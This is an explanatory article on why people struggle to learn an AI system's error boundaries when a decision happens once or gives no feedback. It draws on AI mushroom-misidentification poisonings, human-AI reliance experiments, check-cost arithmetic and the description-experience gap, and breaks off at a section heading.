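# How AI systems can convey their limits to people who get only one try

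## What is a one-shot decision, and why does learning by experience fail there?

A one-shot decision is one that a person makes only once, or one where they never learn from the outcome whether the advice behind it was right. People mostly learn what a tool cannot do by watching it fail. When an AI system advises on a one-shot decision, they either don't get to use it a second time or never find out that it failed.

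In November 2025, a man in his seventies picked wild mushrooms in Nara Prefecture, Japan, that looked to him like shiitake or oyster mushrooms. According to SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after* (2025), he tried to show them to a local botanical garden the next day, but the staff were unavailable, so he sent a photo to an AI. It identified them as edible shiitake or oyster mushrooms. He grilled and ate them, started vomiting and ended up in hospital, where he recovered fully. The mushrooms were tsukiyotake, a poisonous species that people often confuse with edible ones.

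The man did get feedback, meaning information after the decision on whether the AI's advice was correct, but it came about half an hour after the meal. If he had never relied on the AI for mushrooms before, this was also his first failure (the first time a system errs while a given user depends on it), so he had no earlier, less serious mistake to learn from.

### Knowing when an AI errs

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines two terms that help describe what he lacked. A mental model is a user's working beliefs about what a system does and when it fails. The error boundary is the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Formally, the AI recommends an action h(x) for a case x, and the error boundary is a function f that labels each pair (x, h(x)) "true" if the recommendation is correct and "false" if it is not. In its simplest form, the mental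 model is also a function, which assigns "true" or "false" to x′, the features of the case that the user can see. Where the two functions disagree, the user either follows the AI when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejects it when it is right (under-reliance).

An accuracy figure isn't enough, because people can do better if they also know which cases the AI gets wrong. In the paper's experiments, participants earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button to get the right answer, which earned and cost them nothing. Suppose the AI errs in 10% of rounds. Someone who knows only that figure does best to accept everything, and makes 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 cents a round on average. If the error rate is the same but all the errors fall on one recognisable type of case, someone who knows the type can press the button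 there, accept the rest, and make 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 cents a round on average.

Learning where an AI goes wrong took effort even in a very simple experiment. Participants watched objects pass along a simulated production line while an AI called Marvin labelled each one defective or sound. They couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could only learn when Marvin was wrong. For one participant, Marvin erred on every small circle and on nothing else. This participant lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, then lost more on small blue circles, then made another mistake on a red one, and only then worked out that colour was irrelevant. Most of this participant's wrong decisions came before round 45. The objects had three visible features, only two of which mattered, Marvin's errors followed a perfectly regular pattern, and participants saw the result of every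 round.

In a test with a fuzzier boundary, Marvin erred on 85% of the cases inside the pattern and 15% of those outside it. The share of people choosing correctly barely improved and stayed near half. These results may overstate how well the typical user would do, because the researchers discarded the worst-performing quarter of participants to remove spam.

Learning by experience depends on the reward at the end of each round, because without it people have nothing to revise their mental model against. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people came to rely more on helpful AI advisors than on unhelpful ones only when they received feedback.

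Mushrooms have a much nastier error boundary than small circles. The company Quesma gave AI models 1,040 photos of species that grow in Poland and asked for the Latin name. The models recognised the parasol mushroom, a popular edible, 82% of the time. They recognised the death cap 46% of the time, and in 17% of cases named an edible species instead. For the fool's funnel, a deadly white mushroom, the share of answers naming an edible species was 49%. In a follow-up by Quesma the best model got 65% of its first guesses right, an average that conceals all of this variation. (When the company let the models answer freely, they still took some poisonous species for edible ones, but almost always with a warning.)

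Even the species-by-species figures are hard to use, because they start from the true species, which the forager doesn't know. The forager needs to know how likely a mushroom is to be poisonous when the AI has called it edible, and that depends on how common the poisonous lookalikes are where the mushroom grew. Bansal and colleagues call the general problem a representation mismatch, meaning that the user may not be able to see the features that separate an AI's successes from its errors.

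### Three conditions that close off experience

"You only get one try" can mean that the decision comes only once, that feedback is missing, or that the first error is irreversible. These situations often occur together, but each allows different remedies.

The newspaper commentator 董 (2026), in *AI辨菇，当心一键中毒*, describes a man in Shijiazhuang who asked an AI what it would cost him to cancel a plane ticket. The answer was under 100 yuan, but the airline kept 600. He found out straight away and the loss was bearable, so the only problem was that the lesson came too late for that ticket. The obvious remedy is other people's experience. Many travellers cancel tickets and see the fee, so anyone who collected those outcomes could publish how often the AI's quotes are right. Practising on old cases with known answers would also work.

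Missing feedback is harder to notice. *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026), a fact-checking account from Hangzhou by 杭州辟谣, describes a woman in Hong Kong who found an unfamiliar small crab in a dish of cooked seafood. An AI identified it as a highly poisonous species, and she threw the whole dish away. The account treats this as a lucky escape, and perhaps it was, but she would also have thrown the dish away and stayed well if the AI had misidentified a harmless crab. She could repeat the experience fifty times without learning whether the AI identifies crabs accurately.

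Feedback can also arrive late or have several possible causes. A French government notice, Service-Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), puts the onset of mushroom poisoning at a few hours to more than 12 hours after the meal. It also lists poor storage and undercooking among the causes, so getting sick doesn't prove that the mushroom was misidentified. Using the system more doesn't solve these problems, and other users' impressions may not help much, since those users may not know the right answer either. The right answer has to come from outside, for instance from an expert who examines a sample of the cases.

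Irreversible errors are different again, because the feedback may be clear and the decision may recur every summer, but people can learn from the error only by suffering harm that nobody would choose. In the Chinese newspaper 长江日报, *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天* (2026) describes a family of three who gathered mushrooms on a hillside outing. To avoid a risk, they checked the mushrooms with an AI identification tool, which labelled them "non-toxic". After the family ate them, the nine-year-old son went into acute liver failure and spent eight days in intensive care before he recovered.

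Without a second try, a person can only reduce the risk before acting, by asking an expert, practising where mistakes do no harm, or changing the decision so that a mistake does little harm. The last is often the easiest. Someone who asks an AI which files are safe to delete can make a backup first, and a wrong answer then takes ten minutes to fix. Someone eating a wild mushroom has no equivalent safeguard, because cooking, frying and drying all leave intact the toxin that poisoned the boy. A wrong answer can also add to the damage after the meal. A medical review, *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, warns that recognition apps may falsely reassure people and so delay a visit to the doctor.

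### When a check is worth its cost

Checking before acting is the only remedy that works under all three conditions, provided that a reliable check exists. But checking takes effort, and nobody checks everything. A short calculation shows when it is worth that effort.

Let p be the chance that this particular answer is wrong, c the cost of checking it, and L the loss if an error goes undetected. Acting without a check costs p × L on average. Checking costs c and, if the check catches the error, nothing more. Checking is therefore the cheaper course whenever p × L is greater than c, which is to say whenever

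p > c / L.

Suppose a trip to a pharmacist who knows mushrooms costs 50, counting time and travel, and a poisoning costs 50,000 in the same currency. The threshold is 50 / 50,000, or 0.1%, so the forager should check unless the chance of error is below that. For a poisoning that can kill, 50,000 is if anything too low, and a higher L would lower the threshold further. In the production-line game, pressing the button means forgoing 4 cents, and an accepted error leaves the player 20 cents worse off than an accepted correct answer, so the same rule gives a threshold of 20%. A 10% error rate is therefore low enough to justify trusting Marvin but far too high to justify trusting a mushroom app.

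The risk from current tools is far above the 0.1% threshold. According to a regional news report, *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, a study in the journal *npj Science of Food* tested 12 tools on more than 100 photographs, and the best failed almost one time in seven. Many misidentifications are harmless, such as mistaking one edible bolete for another, but even if only one error in ten were dangerous, the risk would be more than ten times the threshold.

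Progress in AI will not settle the matter by itself. *真相来了丨极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张 and 胡, 2026), a Chinese state television report, quotes the computer scientist Xu Peng, who grants that AI is now very likely to be right but advises against using it for life-and-death judgments because it never reaches 100%. His advice is sound for mushrooms, but his reason needs adjusting, since no pharmacist reaches 100% either. The chance of a dangerous error has to be below c/L, and a tool whose answers were dangerously wrong 1% of the time would still be at ten times that threshold.

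The rule assumes that the check catches every error. If it catches only a share d of them, the threshold rises to c/(d × L), so a check that misses half the errors is worth making only when the chance of an error is above 0.2%. The rule also assumes that c is fixed, but c can change from one day to the next. It jumped for the man in Nara when he found no staff at the botanical garden, and he was unwilling to wait.

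Checking an AI's answer may also burden other people. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) reports that since the summer of 2026, thousands of people made anxious by a quick AI search have been swamping the phone lines of French poison centres and exhausting the staff. Each call takes only a few minutes of the caller's time, but it adds to the centre's workload, so telling people to check every answer creates more work than callers see.

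### How much experience would be enough

The rule requires a value for p. Could a careful user get one from a personal track record? Suppose somebody has used an AI n times, checked every answer, and found no errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

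Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With any error rate above 3/n, n tries in a row without an error would happen less than 5% of the time.

The upper bound on the error rate falls slowly as error-free uses accumulate. After ten, the rate could still be one in four, and after a hundred it could still be about 3%. Getting the bound below the 0.1% in the mushroom example takes about 3,000 checked uses without an error, which is more than eight years at one a day. At 50 a check, that would cost 150,000, three times the loss the user was trying to avoid. The ratio is the same for any loss L and cost per check c, because the user needs 3L/c checks, which cost 3L in total.

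Three thousand uses without an apparent problem are little evidence that a system is reliable if the user had no way to check for errors. A short record will also usually contain no rare failures, even if the system sometimes has them.

The record also has to come from the same system and the same mix of cases. Developers update their models, and Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a more accurate version of an AI could worsen people's joint results with it, because it erred where users had learned to trust the old version. The mix of cases can change too. Service-Public warns foragers that poisonous mushrooms can grow where they picked edible ones in another year.

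No single user will assemble such a record for a one-shot decision. A developer or a testing laboratory can, because 3,000 cases with known answers are a modest test set, which can also show where the errors cluster. But then the tester has the knowledge, and the person with the basket of mushrooms has only what somebody chose to pass on. The question is what, if anything, can give that person the knowledge that would otherwise come from experience.

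## How do people judge an AI when no feedback arrives?

Someone who brings a one-shot decision to an AI has usually used it for something else first. The forager may have asked the same chatbot for a recipe and a translation, and both looked fine. Those answers are weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable about mushrooms, but they may be the only evidence the forager has, and people draw conclusions from such evidence.

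### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe this habit formally. A person starts with a belief b(x | f), a number between 0 and 1, that a language model f will answer a question x correctly. After seeing how the model answers a different question, x′, the person forms a new belief, b(x | x′, f). The researchers call the rule for this update the human generalization function.

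To find out what the rule looks like, the researchers recruited people on the survey site Prolific, showed them a question and asked how likely a language model was to get it right. They then showed people how a model had answered another question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers never named the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. They collected 18,972 such judgements.

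With randomly chosen pairs of questions, people mostly kept their first estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that seemed likely to change it. The changes on those pairs were regular enough to predict. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, on the survey. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the AI being judged had answered x′ correctly.

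BERT's predictions suggest that people are more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% against 32% on average). They also suggest that a right answer to an easy question does little to raise people's confidence about a hard one, whereas a wrong answer to an easy question makes them doubt the hard one too. This is a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who can't add probably can't do calculus. It works for an AI only if the AI's abilities are related to one another in the way human abilities are.

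People who saw a model work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. But Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, solved the economics problem and still made a mistake in the arithmetic. It also correctly tracked which positions the players in a soccer team held after a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identical puzzle.

### How a better model can do worse

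Developers usually score a model on a fixed set of questions. If p(x) is the share of question x in that set, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x)).

In ordinary use nobody fixes the set. People choose what to ask, partly by what they believe the model can do. If h(x | f) is the share of question x among those that people give to model f, then what Vafa and colleagues call its human-deployed performance is

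Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)).

In their example, two models get every arithmetic question right. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. The second model does at least as well on any fixed test, because it gets right everything that the first does. A user who tries the first model may see that it can only do arithmetic and use it only for that. The same user sees the second model solve some advanced problems, concludes that it can do maths, and gives it all three types of question. With 100 questions of each type, the first model is given only the arithmetic and gets 100 out of 100 right, while the second gets 200 out of 300.

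The user of the second model ends up with 100 more right answers, but also 100 more wrong ones. The better model therefore leaves them worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

The researchers prove that this can happen with any two models where one gets right everything that the other does, as long as neither is always right or always wrong. Some pattern of human choices will make the weaker model perform better in use. The proof doesn't show that people actually choose that way, so they also scored eight real models on how well their results matched people's expectations. Let y be 1 if the model gets a question right and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the person's belief beforehand. The score for one question is

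y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Confidence earns credit when the model is right, and doubt earns credit when it is wrong. The weight α sets how much the second kind of credit counts. Somebody with belief b should use the model when b is at least α(1 − b), which is to say when b is at least α/(1 + α). An α of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and an α of 99 gives one of 99%. (The mushroom example earlier, where the chance of error had to stay below 0.1%, corresponds to a threshold of 99.9%.)

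GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). A small model called Alpaca had the highest score at 99% (0.392).

The order reverses because right answers hardly count when α is 99. The score is then close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. That doubt was a little under 40% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, so people gave each model a better than 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed. GPT-4 failed fewer questions, and a low α rewards it for that. But people who have just seen a capable model do well are slightly more confident about the questions it will fail, and a high α penalises that confidence heavily.

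The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small. It comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and relies on BERT's estimates in place of real people's beliefs. The ranking is also out of date, because all eight models date from 2023 or earlier and current models get most of these benchmark questions right. The mechanism behind it still matters if AI systems continue to make errors where people don't expect them, and some later research is relevant to whether they do.

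### Human difficulty as a guide

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) studies human projection, the expectation that tasks that are hard for people will also be hard for an AI. In lab experiments, participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on maths tasks for which human difficulty was no guide to its performance. They relied heavily on human difficulty anyway, even after observing the AI's actual performance many times. This could lead to over-adoption or under-adoption. Making the AI seem less like a person reduced over-adoption.

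They also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Some of its answers were equally useless but differed in how close they came to what a person might have expected to hear. The less humanlike answers reduced users' trust and engagement significantly more. An error that a person could easily have made, like the mushroom mistake in Nara, is therefore less likely to put users off.

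The earlier *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves. They also expected an agent's ability in one area to predict its ability in others, even after seeing evidence that it didn't, and never formed a fully accurate picture of an agent's strengths and weaknesses.

On whether models still surprise people, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites 2025 work by Mancoridis and colleagues on "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy. For example, people would expect a model that can define a metaphor to recognise one in a text. None of this research covers the newest models, and a model that errs less often has fewer chances to surprise people. That is only partly reassuring for someone making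 a one-shot decision, because a single error in an unexpected place could lead them to the wrong choice.

### Five conversations with an advisor

Generalising from an AI's earlier answer makes sense only if people can tell whether that answer was right. Often they can't, because they asked about something they don't know. The most direct evidence on how people judge an AI in this situation comes from the four experiments by Jones and colleagues.

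Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. Intuition was a poor guide, and they got about half of the answers right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments), and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

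In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the advisor was right half the time. Experiment 3 was a harder test of the advisor's influence. The researchers picked the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor was always wrong. The table shows the share of participants the advisor persuaded on the fifth question.

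| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Advisor right 100% of the time before | Right 50% | Right 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The advisor's record mattered a great deal when people received feedback. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right all four times. The bad advisor was more persuasive in the last row, but the difference could be due to chance. In Experiment 3, researchers randomly assigned feedback among 420 people, which rules out the possibility that Experiments 1 and 2 differed only because they took place at different times with different students.

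One might expect people to be wary at first and to warm to the advisor as it proved itself. Mostly they started out trusting and lost trust when they saw errors. In Experiment 1 the advisor that was always wrong won 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, as the feedback came in. In Experiment 2, without feedback, its success showed no trend at all. Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors, this time with feedback for everyone. In first conversations where advisor and participant disagreed, GPT-5 won 83% of the time and the human advisors 50%. After four correct answers GPT-5 was at 90%, which is not a significant rise. (The first conversations contained more true claims than the last ones did, which may have hidden some growth in trust. A comparison that corrected for this found a rise from 74% to 90%, though another version of the same check was inconclusive.)

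For a one-shot decision, the user's initial trust in the AI matters most, because the user won't have later conversations and nothing has happened yet that could lower that trust.

Participants had also read an instruction that "the advisor may not always be correct" and that they should think critically, yet they still relied on it heavily. Every group read this instruction, so the experiments can't show whether it helped. The tests of disclaimers discussed later address that question.

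Without feedback, people still noticed some difference between the advisors. After Experiment 2, they estimated on a seven-point scale how often the advisor had been wrong, and gave the advisor that was always wrong a 4.0 and the one that was always right a 3.0. But this made no difference to whether they followed the advice. Even when they got feedback, people could follow an advisor they considered unreliable. In Experiment 1, participants rated the bad advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and 61% of them still adopted its answer to the last question. About 40% would have switched by chance because they were unsure to begin with, but 61% is clearly above that.

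### What people can catch without help

In the first conversation, however, before the advisor had any record, true claims did better than false ones. These conversations were about questions participants felt sure of. In Experiments 1 and 2 together, the advisor won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Participants in Experiment 3 who got no feedback showed no detectable difference (65% against 59%), but the gap reappears when all four experiments are combined (82% against 60%). So people have some ability to resist a false claim on its merits.

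The advantage of true claims over false ones depends on how sure people were of their own answer beforehand. Jones and colleagues estimate that it was about 17 percentage points among people who had been 90% confident, and about one point among those who had been 50% confident. The advantage also appeared only in conversation, and false claims did as well as true ones when the advisor stated an answer without arguing for it.

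This is little help to someone who asks because they don't know. The forager with an unfamiliar mushroom has no firm belief that a false claim would contradict, and truth has almost no advantage when people are that unsure. Feeling sure doesn't reliably protect people either. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The questions were meant to be tricky, so people may do better on everyday matters. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a field were no harder to persuade in it, though people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

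More surprisingly, participants who got no feedback resisted many of the advisor's wrong answers in the early conversations but still relied on it just as much in the last one. The researchers suggest that participants may have been confident enough to stick to their own answers, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

The experiments have clear limits. The only tests without feedback used psychology students at one American university, who earned nothing extra for being right, and the conversations all took place in one session. Most importantly, the advisor's errors were deliberate. The researchers had instructed it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, and it always disagreed with the participant at the end. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom by accident hasn't been instructed to persuade anyone, and it may hedge. The percentages therefore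 can't be used to estimate how often people follow bad advice in daily life. The comparison between people with and without feedback is much more reliable, because both groups faced the same persuasive advisor. Participants also went through repeated trials, and the section on testing discusses what such trials can show about a person's only try.

### Agreement as a stand-in for feedback

If nobody tells people whether an AI is right, they can still check whether it agrees with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three experiments that tested whether people do this. Participants read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw a machine learning model's prediction and gave a final answer.

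In the first experiment, 301 people began with 20 cases that most people feel confident about, according to a pilot study. The model agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group, but it was right on 70% in every group. To keep accuracy constant, whenever the researchers made the model disagree with the majority on a case the majority got right, they also made it disagree on a case the majority got wrong. Nobody received any feedback. Ten difficult cases followed, on which the model made the same predictions for everyone.

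People who had seen more agreement followed the model more on those ten cases, whether it was right or wrong. They also thought it was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand, although the amount of agreement was, by design, unrelated to how good the model was. The group that had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer more often than the group that had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect.

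As a rule of thumb, agreement isn't foolish. A little algebra shows when it works. Suppose that on two-option questions where a person feels confident, they are right with probability u, and the AI is right with probability a. If their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

u·a + (1 − u)(1 − a).

If the person is always right (u = 1), the rate of agreement equals a, the AI's accuracy. If the person is right 90% of the time, an AI that is 95% accurate will agree with them on only 86% of questions and look worse than it is. Jones and colleagues' participants were right 55% of the time when they felt at least 90% sure. At that u, a perfect AI would agree with the person 55% of the time and one that is always wrong would agree 45% of the time, a difference too small for anyone to detect in a handful of questions.

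The AI and the user may also make the same errors. An AI that has learned from human writing can pick up common misconceptions, and a user who shares them will mistake its agreement for accuracy. In the first experiment, the model that agreed with the majority on everything was wrong exactly where most people were wrong. A user who judges an AI by agreement will also find it unreliable when it is right and they are wrong, which is when it has the most to offer them.

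Even if an AI knows its own limits perfectly, people still have trouble judging it, because the cases they can check are rarely the ones they need help with. A forager who tries an app on the parasol mushrooms they have picked for years is judging it by whether it agrees with them. The models in Quesma's trial were much better at identifying parasols than death caps, so a good result on parasols would have misled the forager about death caps, which are deadly. Lu and Yin warn that people may over-generalise in this way when a model's accuracy differs between types of case.

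Their third experiment adds a complication for people who feel out of their depth. The researchers varied whether agreements and disagreements fell on cases where people felt sure or unsure. If the agreements had been on cases where people felt sure, a disagreement on another such case reduced their reliance on the model. If the agreements had been on cases where they felt unsure, the same kind of disagreement made no significant difference. A novice who mostly nods along may therefore fail to take alarm when the AI contradicts one of the few things they do know. (This analysis leaves out about a quarter of the participants, whom the researchers dropped to make the groups comparable, so it is weaker evidence than the first experiment.)

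The second experiment, with 466 people, tested what displaces the habit. After the first 20 cases, participants learned how accurate the model had been on those cases, either 50% or 80%. From then on they relied on that figure, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect. This is encouraging when the figure describes the case at hand, but risky when it is an average over very different cases.

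### Too little reliance

An experiment from July 2026 suggests that people may trust AI too little, contrary to the evidence so far. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to have been over 21 when the photograph was taken. A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information, in this case an AI whose workings participants didn't know. After each estimate, an "AI Assistant" classified the person as more likely over 21 or more likely under 21. Participants could then revise their estimate before moving to the next face. The procedure never revealed the person's true age.

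Participants left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of cases. Some of this was reasonable, because the AI's answer often matched what they already thought. But they also adjusted too little when it didn't. When they had put the chance that somebody was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI's answer was "over", their average estimate rose from about 3% to 32%, which still favored their original judgment. If an estimate above 50% counts as a vote for "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before they saw the AI's answer and 66.2% afterwards. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, and nine in ten participants would have done better by copying it.

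Even after practice with feedback, people can do worse with an AI's help than they would by copying its answers. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 58 volunteers labeled blood vessels in video clips as flowing or stalled, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. They labeled 40 clips with the aid and saw the correct answers, then labeled 40 more without feedback. The weakest group scored 67%, up from 51% without the aid but below the aid's own 75%.

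The form of the advice probably partly explains why the students in one experiment followed a bad advisor while the people judging faces ignored a decent one. Jones and colleagues' advisor gave arguments, whereas the AI Assistant gave only a verdict. In Experiment 3, which compared the two forms directly, conversations persuaded people 42% of the time and bare statements 17% of the time. The task may matter as well, since most people think they can judge a face but few think they can solve a probability puzzle. The experiments also used different measures, and a person can shift an estimate without changing sides.

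In both experiments, people's reliance on the AI did not track whether it was right. Participants in the face experiment adjusted their estimates in much the same way whether the AI was correct or wrong, and 160 rounds did not change how they used its advice. In such conditions, reliance seems to depend on how the advice looks and how sure the person already feels. This can lead people to rely on the AI too much or too little, without being able to tell which.

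Kovach and colleagues also gave half of their participants a description of the AI that included its overall accuracy, about 76%. Each recommendation then came with a reminder of how often the AI was right about people over and under 21. This information had almost no effect on how people revised their estimates and barely changed their view of the AI. At the end, participants who had received it estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those who had not.

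That seems to contradict Lu and Yin, whose participants did respond to a stated accuracy. The most likely explanation is that Lu and Yin compared people who heard 50% with people who heard 80%, and either number could have surprised them. The people judging faces had already assumed an accuracy fairly close to the true one, so the figure gave them little reason to act differently. If that is right, a description can change behaviour when it contradicts what people would have assumed. Describing a rare and serious failure in a system that otherwise works well could therefore change behaviour, provided that people give the description as much weight as their own experience.

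## Does being told about a rare failure work like living through one?

Psychologists have compared the two since the early 2000s, mostly with gambles for small sums. One group reads the odds before choosing. The other group never sees the odds and has to learn what each option does by trying it. The difference between the two groups' choices is called the description-experience gap.

### Reading the odds and trying the buttons

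*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested six such choices on 100 students in Haifa. Half of the students read a full description of both options. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each click showed one outcome, drawn at random from that button's gamble, and students could click as often as they liked at no cost. When they had seen enough, they picked one button to play for real money, at 2 cents a point. Each student faced three of the six choices, so 25 students in each group made each choice.

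| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Losing 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Losing 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
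| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third row is the closest to using an AI that rarely fails. Losing 3 for certain is like paying for a check, and taking the gamble is like skipping it. By the rule in the first section, the check is worth paying for if the chance of the loss is above 3/32, or 9.4%, so at 10% it is just worth it. Of the people who had read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had tried the buttons.

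In every row, people who sampled chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than people who read about it did. The average difference was 36 percentage points, and only the difference in the second row was small enough to be due to chance.

Later studies found a smaller gap. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 points. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other was a gamble, and much smaller when both were gambles. Deciding whether to pay for a check is a choice of the first type, so the larger figure is more relevant here. For choices of that type, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. Paying people according to their choices had no detectable effect on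 the gap, but the gap shrank somewhat as people worked through more problems.

### What fifteen uses can reveal

The main cause is that people stop sampling early, and a rare outcome often doesn't turn up in a small sample. The students in Hertwig and colleagues' study clicked a median of 15 times in total across the two buttons. In the pooled data the median was 20, and in 36% of trials at least one possible outcome never appeared.

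What people happened to see strongly affected what they chose. In the third row of the table, 12 of the 25 samplers saw the big loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Only six of the other 13 did.

The same arithmetic applies to somebody trying out an AI. With a failure rate of 5%, the chance of 15 uses without a failure is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. The table gives the share of users who would have seen no failures, assuming they would recognise one.

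| Failure rate | After 15 uses | After 50 uses | After 100 uses | Uses before half of users have seen one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 8% | 1% | 14 |
| 1% | 86% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

Users who do see a failure get the wrong idea too. If an AI fails 5% of the time and each person uses it 15 times, 46% of users will see no failures. The other 54% will see at least one, which is a failure rate of at least 6.7%, higher than the true rate. In the pooled gambling data, the frequencies people saw matched the true odds in only 1% of cases.

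Even professionals with long experience may never see an event that is rare enough. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a vaccine that causes a seizure in two out of every 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing one.

Memory may shrink the sample further by giving recent outcomes more weight. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of a person's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. A rare failure is seldom among the most recent outcomes. However, the evidence for this recency effect is mixed. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found it, nine found no effect and two found the opposite.

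### What is left when people see the true frequencies

Researchers disagree about whether small samples explain the whole gap. Several teams have tried to remove the sampling error, for instance by making everyone draw 100 times or by showing one person's sample to another as a description. The gap in those studies still averaged 14.8 points, but it ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. Some of the methods also caused new problems. If someone never draws the rare prize, for example, the matching description offers a choice between nothing and 3 for certain, which everyone answers the same way.

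Wulff and colleagues avoided these difficulties by searching the pooled data for trials in which people happened to see roughly the true frequencies. They had enough such trials to examine six choice problems separately, and a gap in the usual direction remained in five.

At the University of Nottingham, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, separated the possible causes by experiment. They randomly assigned 198 people to five groups. Each gamble was a virtual deck of cards in two colours, one for each prize. The groups learned about the decks in different ways:

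- One group read the percentages.
- One turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on screen while choosing.
- One did the same without the record, which tested the effect of memory.
- One had the record but didn't know that it covered the whole deck, which tested whether people react to uncertainty about the odds themselves.
- One saw only 18 cards, a number that made it impossible for the colours to appear in their true proportions.

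Overall, the gap was about as large as in earlier research. When the researchers counted choices, seeing the rare card too seldom was the only cause that produced a significant gap by itself. When they fitted a mathematical model of people's preferences, they found signs of a smaller gap even among people who had seen every card, which memory and uncertainty about the odds seemed to produce together. In the model, people who had seen the rare card in its true proportion also appeared to give it too much weight, as did people who read the percentages.

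The experiment had about 40 people per group, so it could easily have missed a gap of a few points and doesn't refute Wulff and colleagues. But it changes the usual interpretation. People who learn from experience may underestimate rare events mostly because they haven't seen them often enough, rather than because experience teaches them to ignore the ones they have seen. If so, showing somebody an accurate sample of an AI's answers, including failures, could work nearly as well as telling them the failure rate (the section on training discusses this kind of practice).

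### Why a description can beat experience

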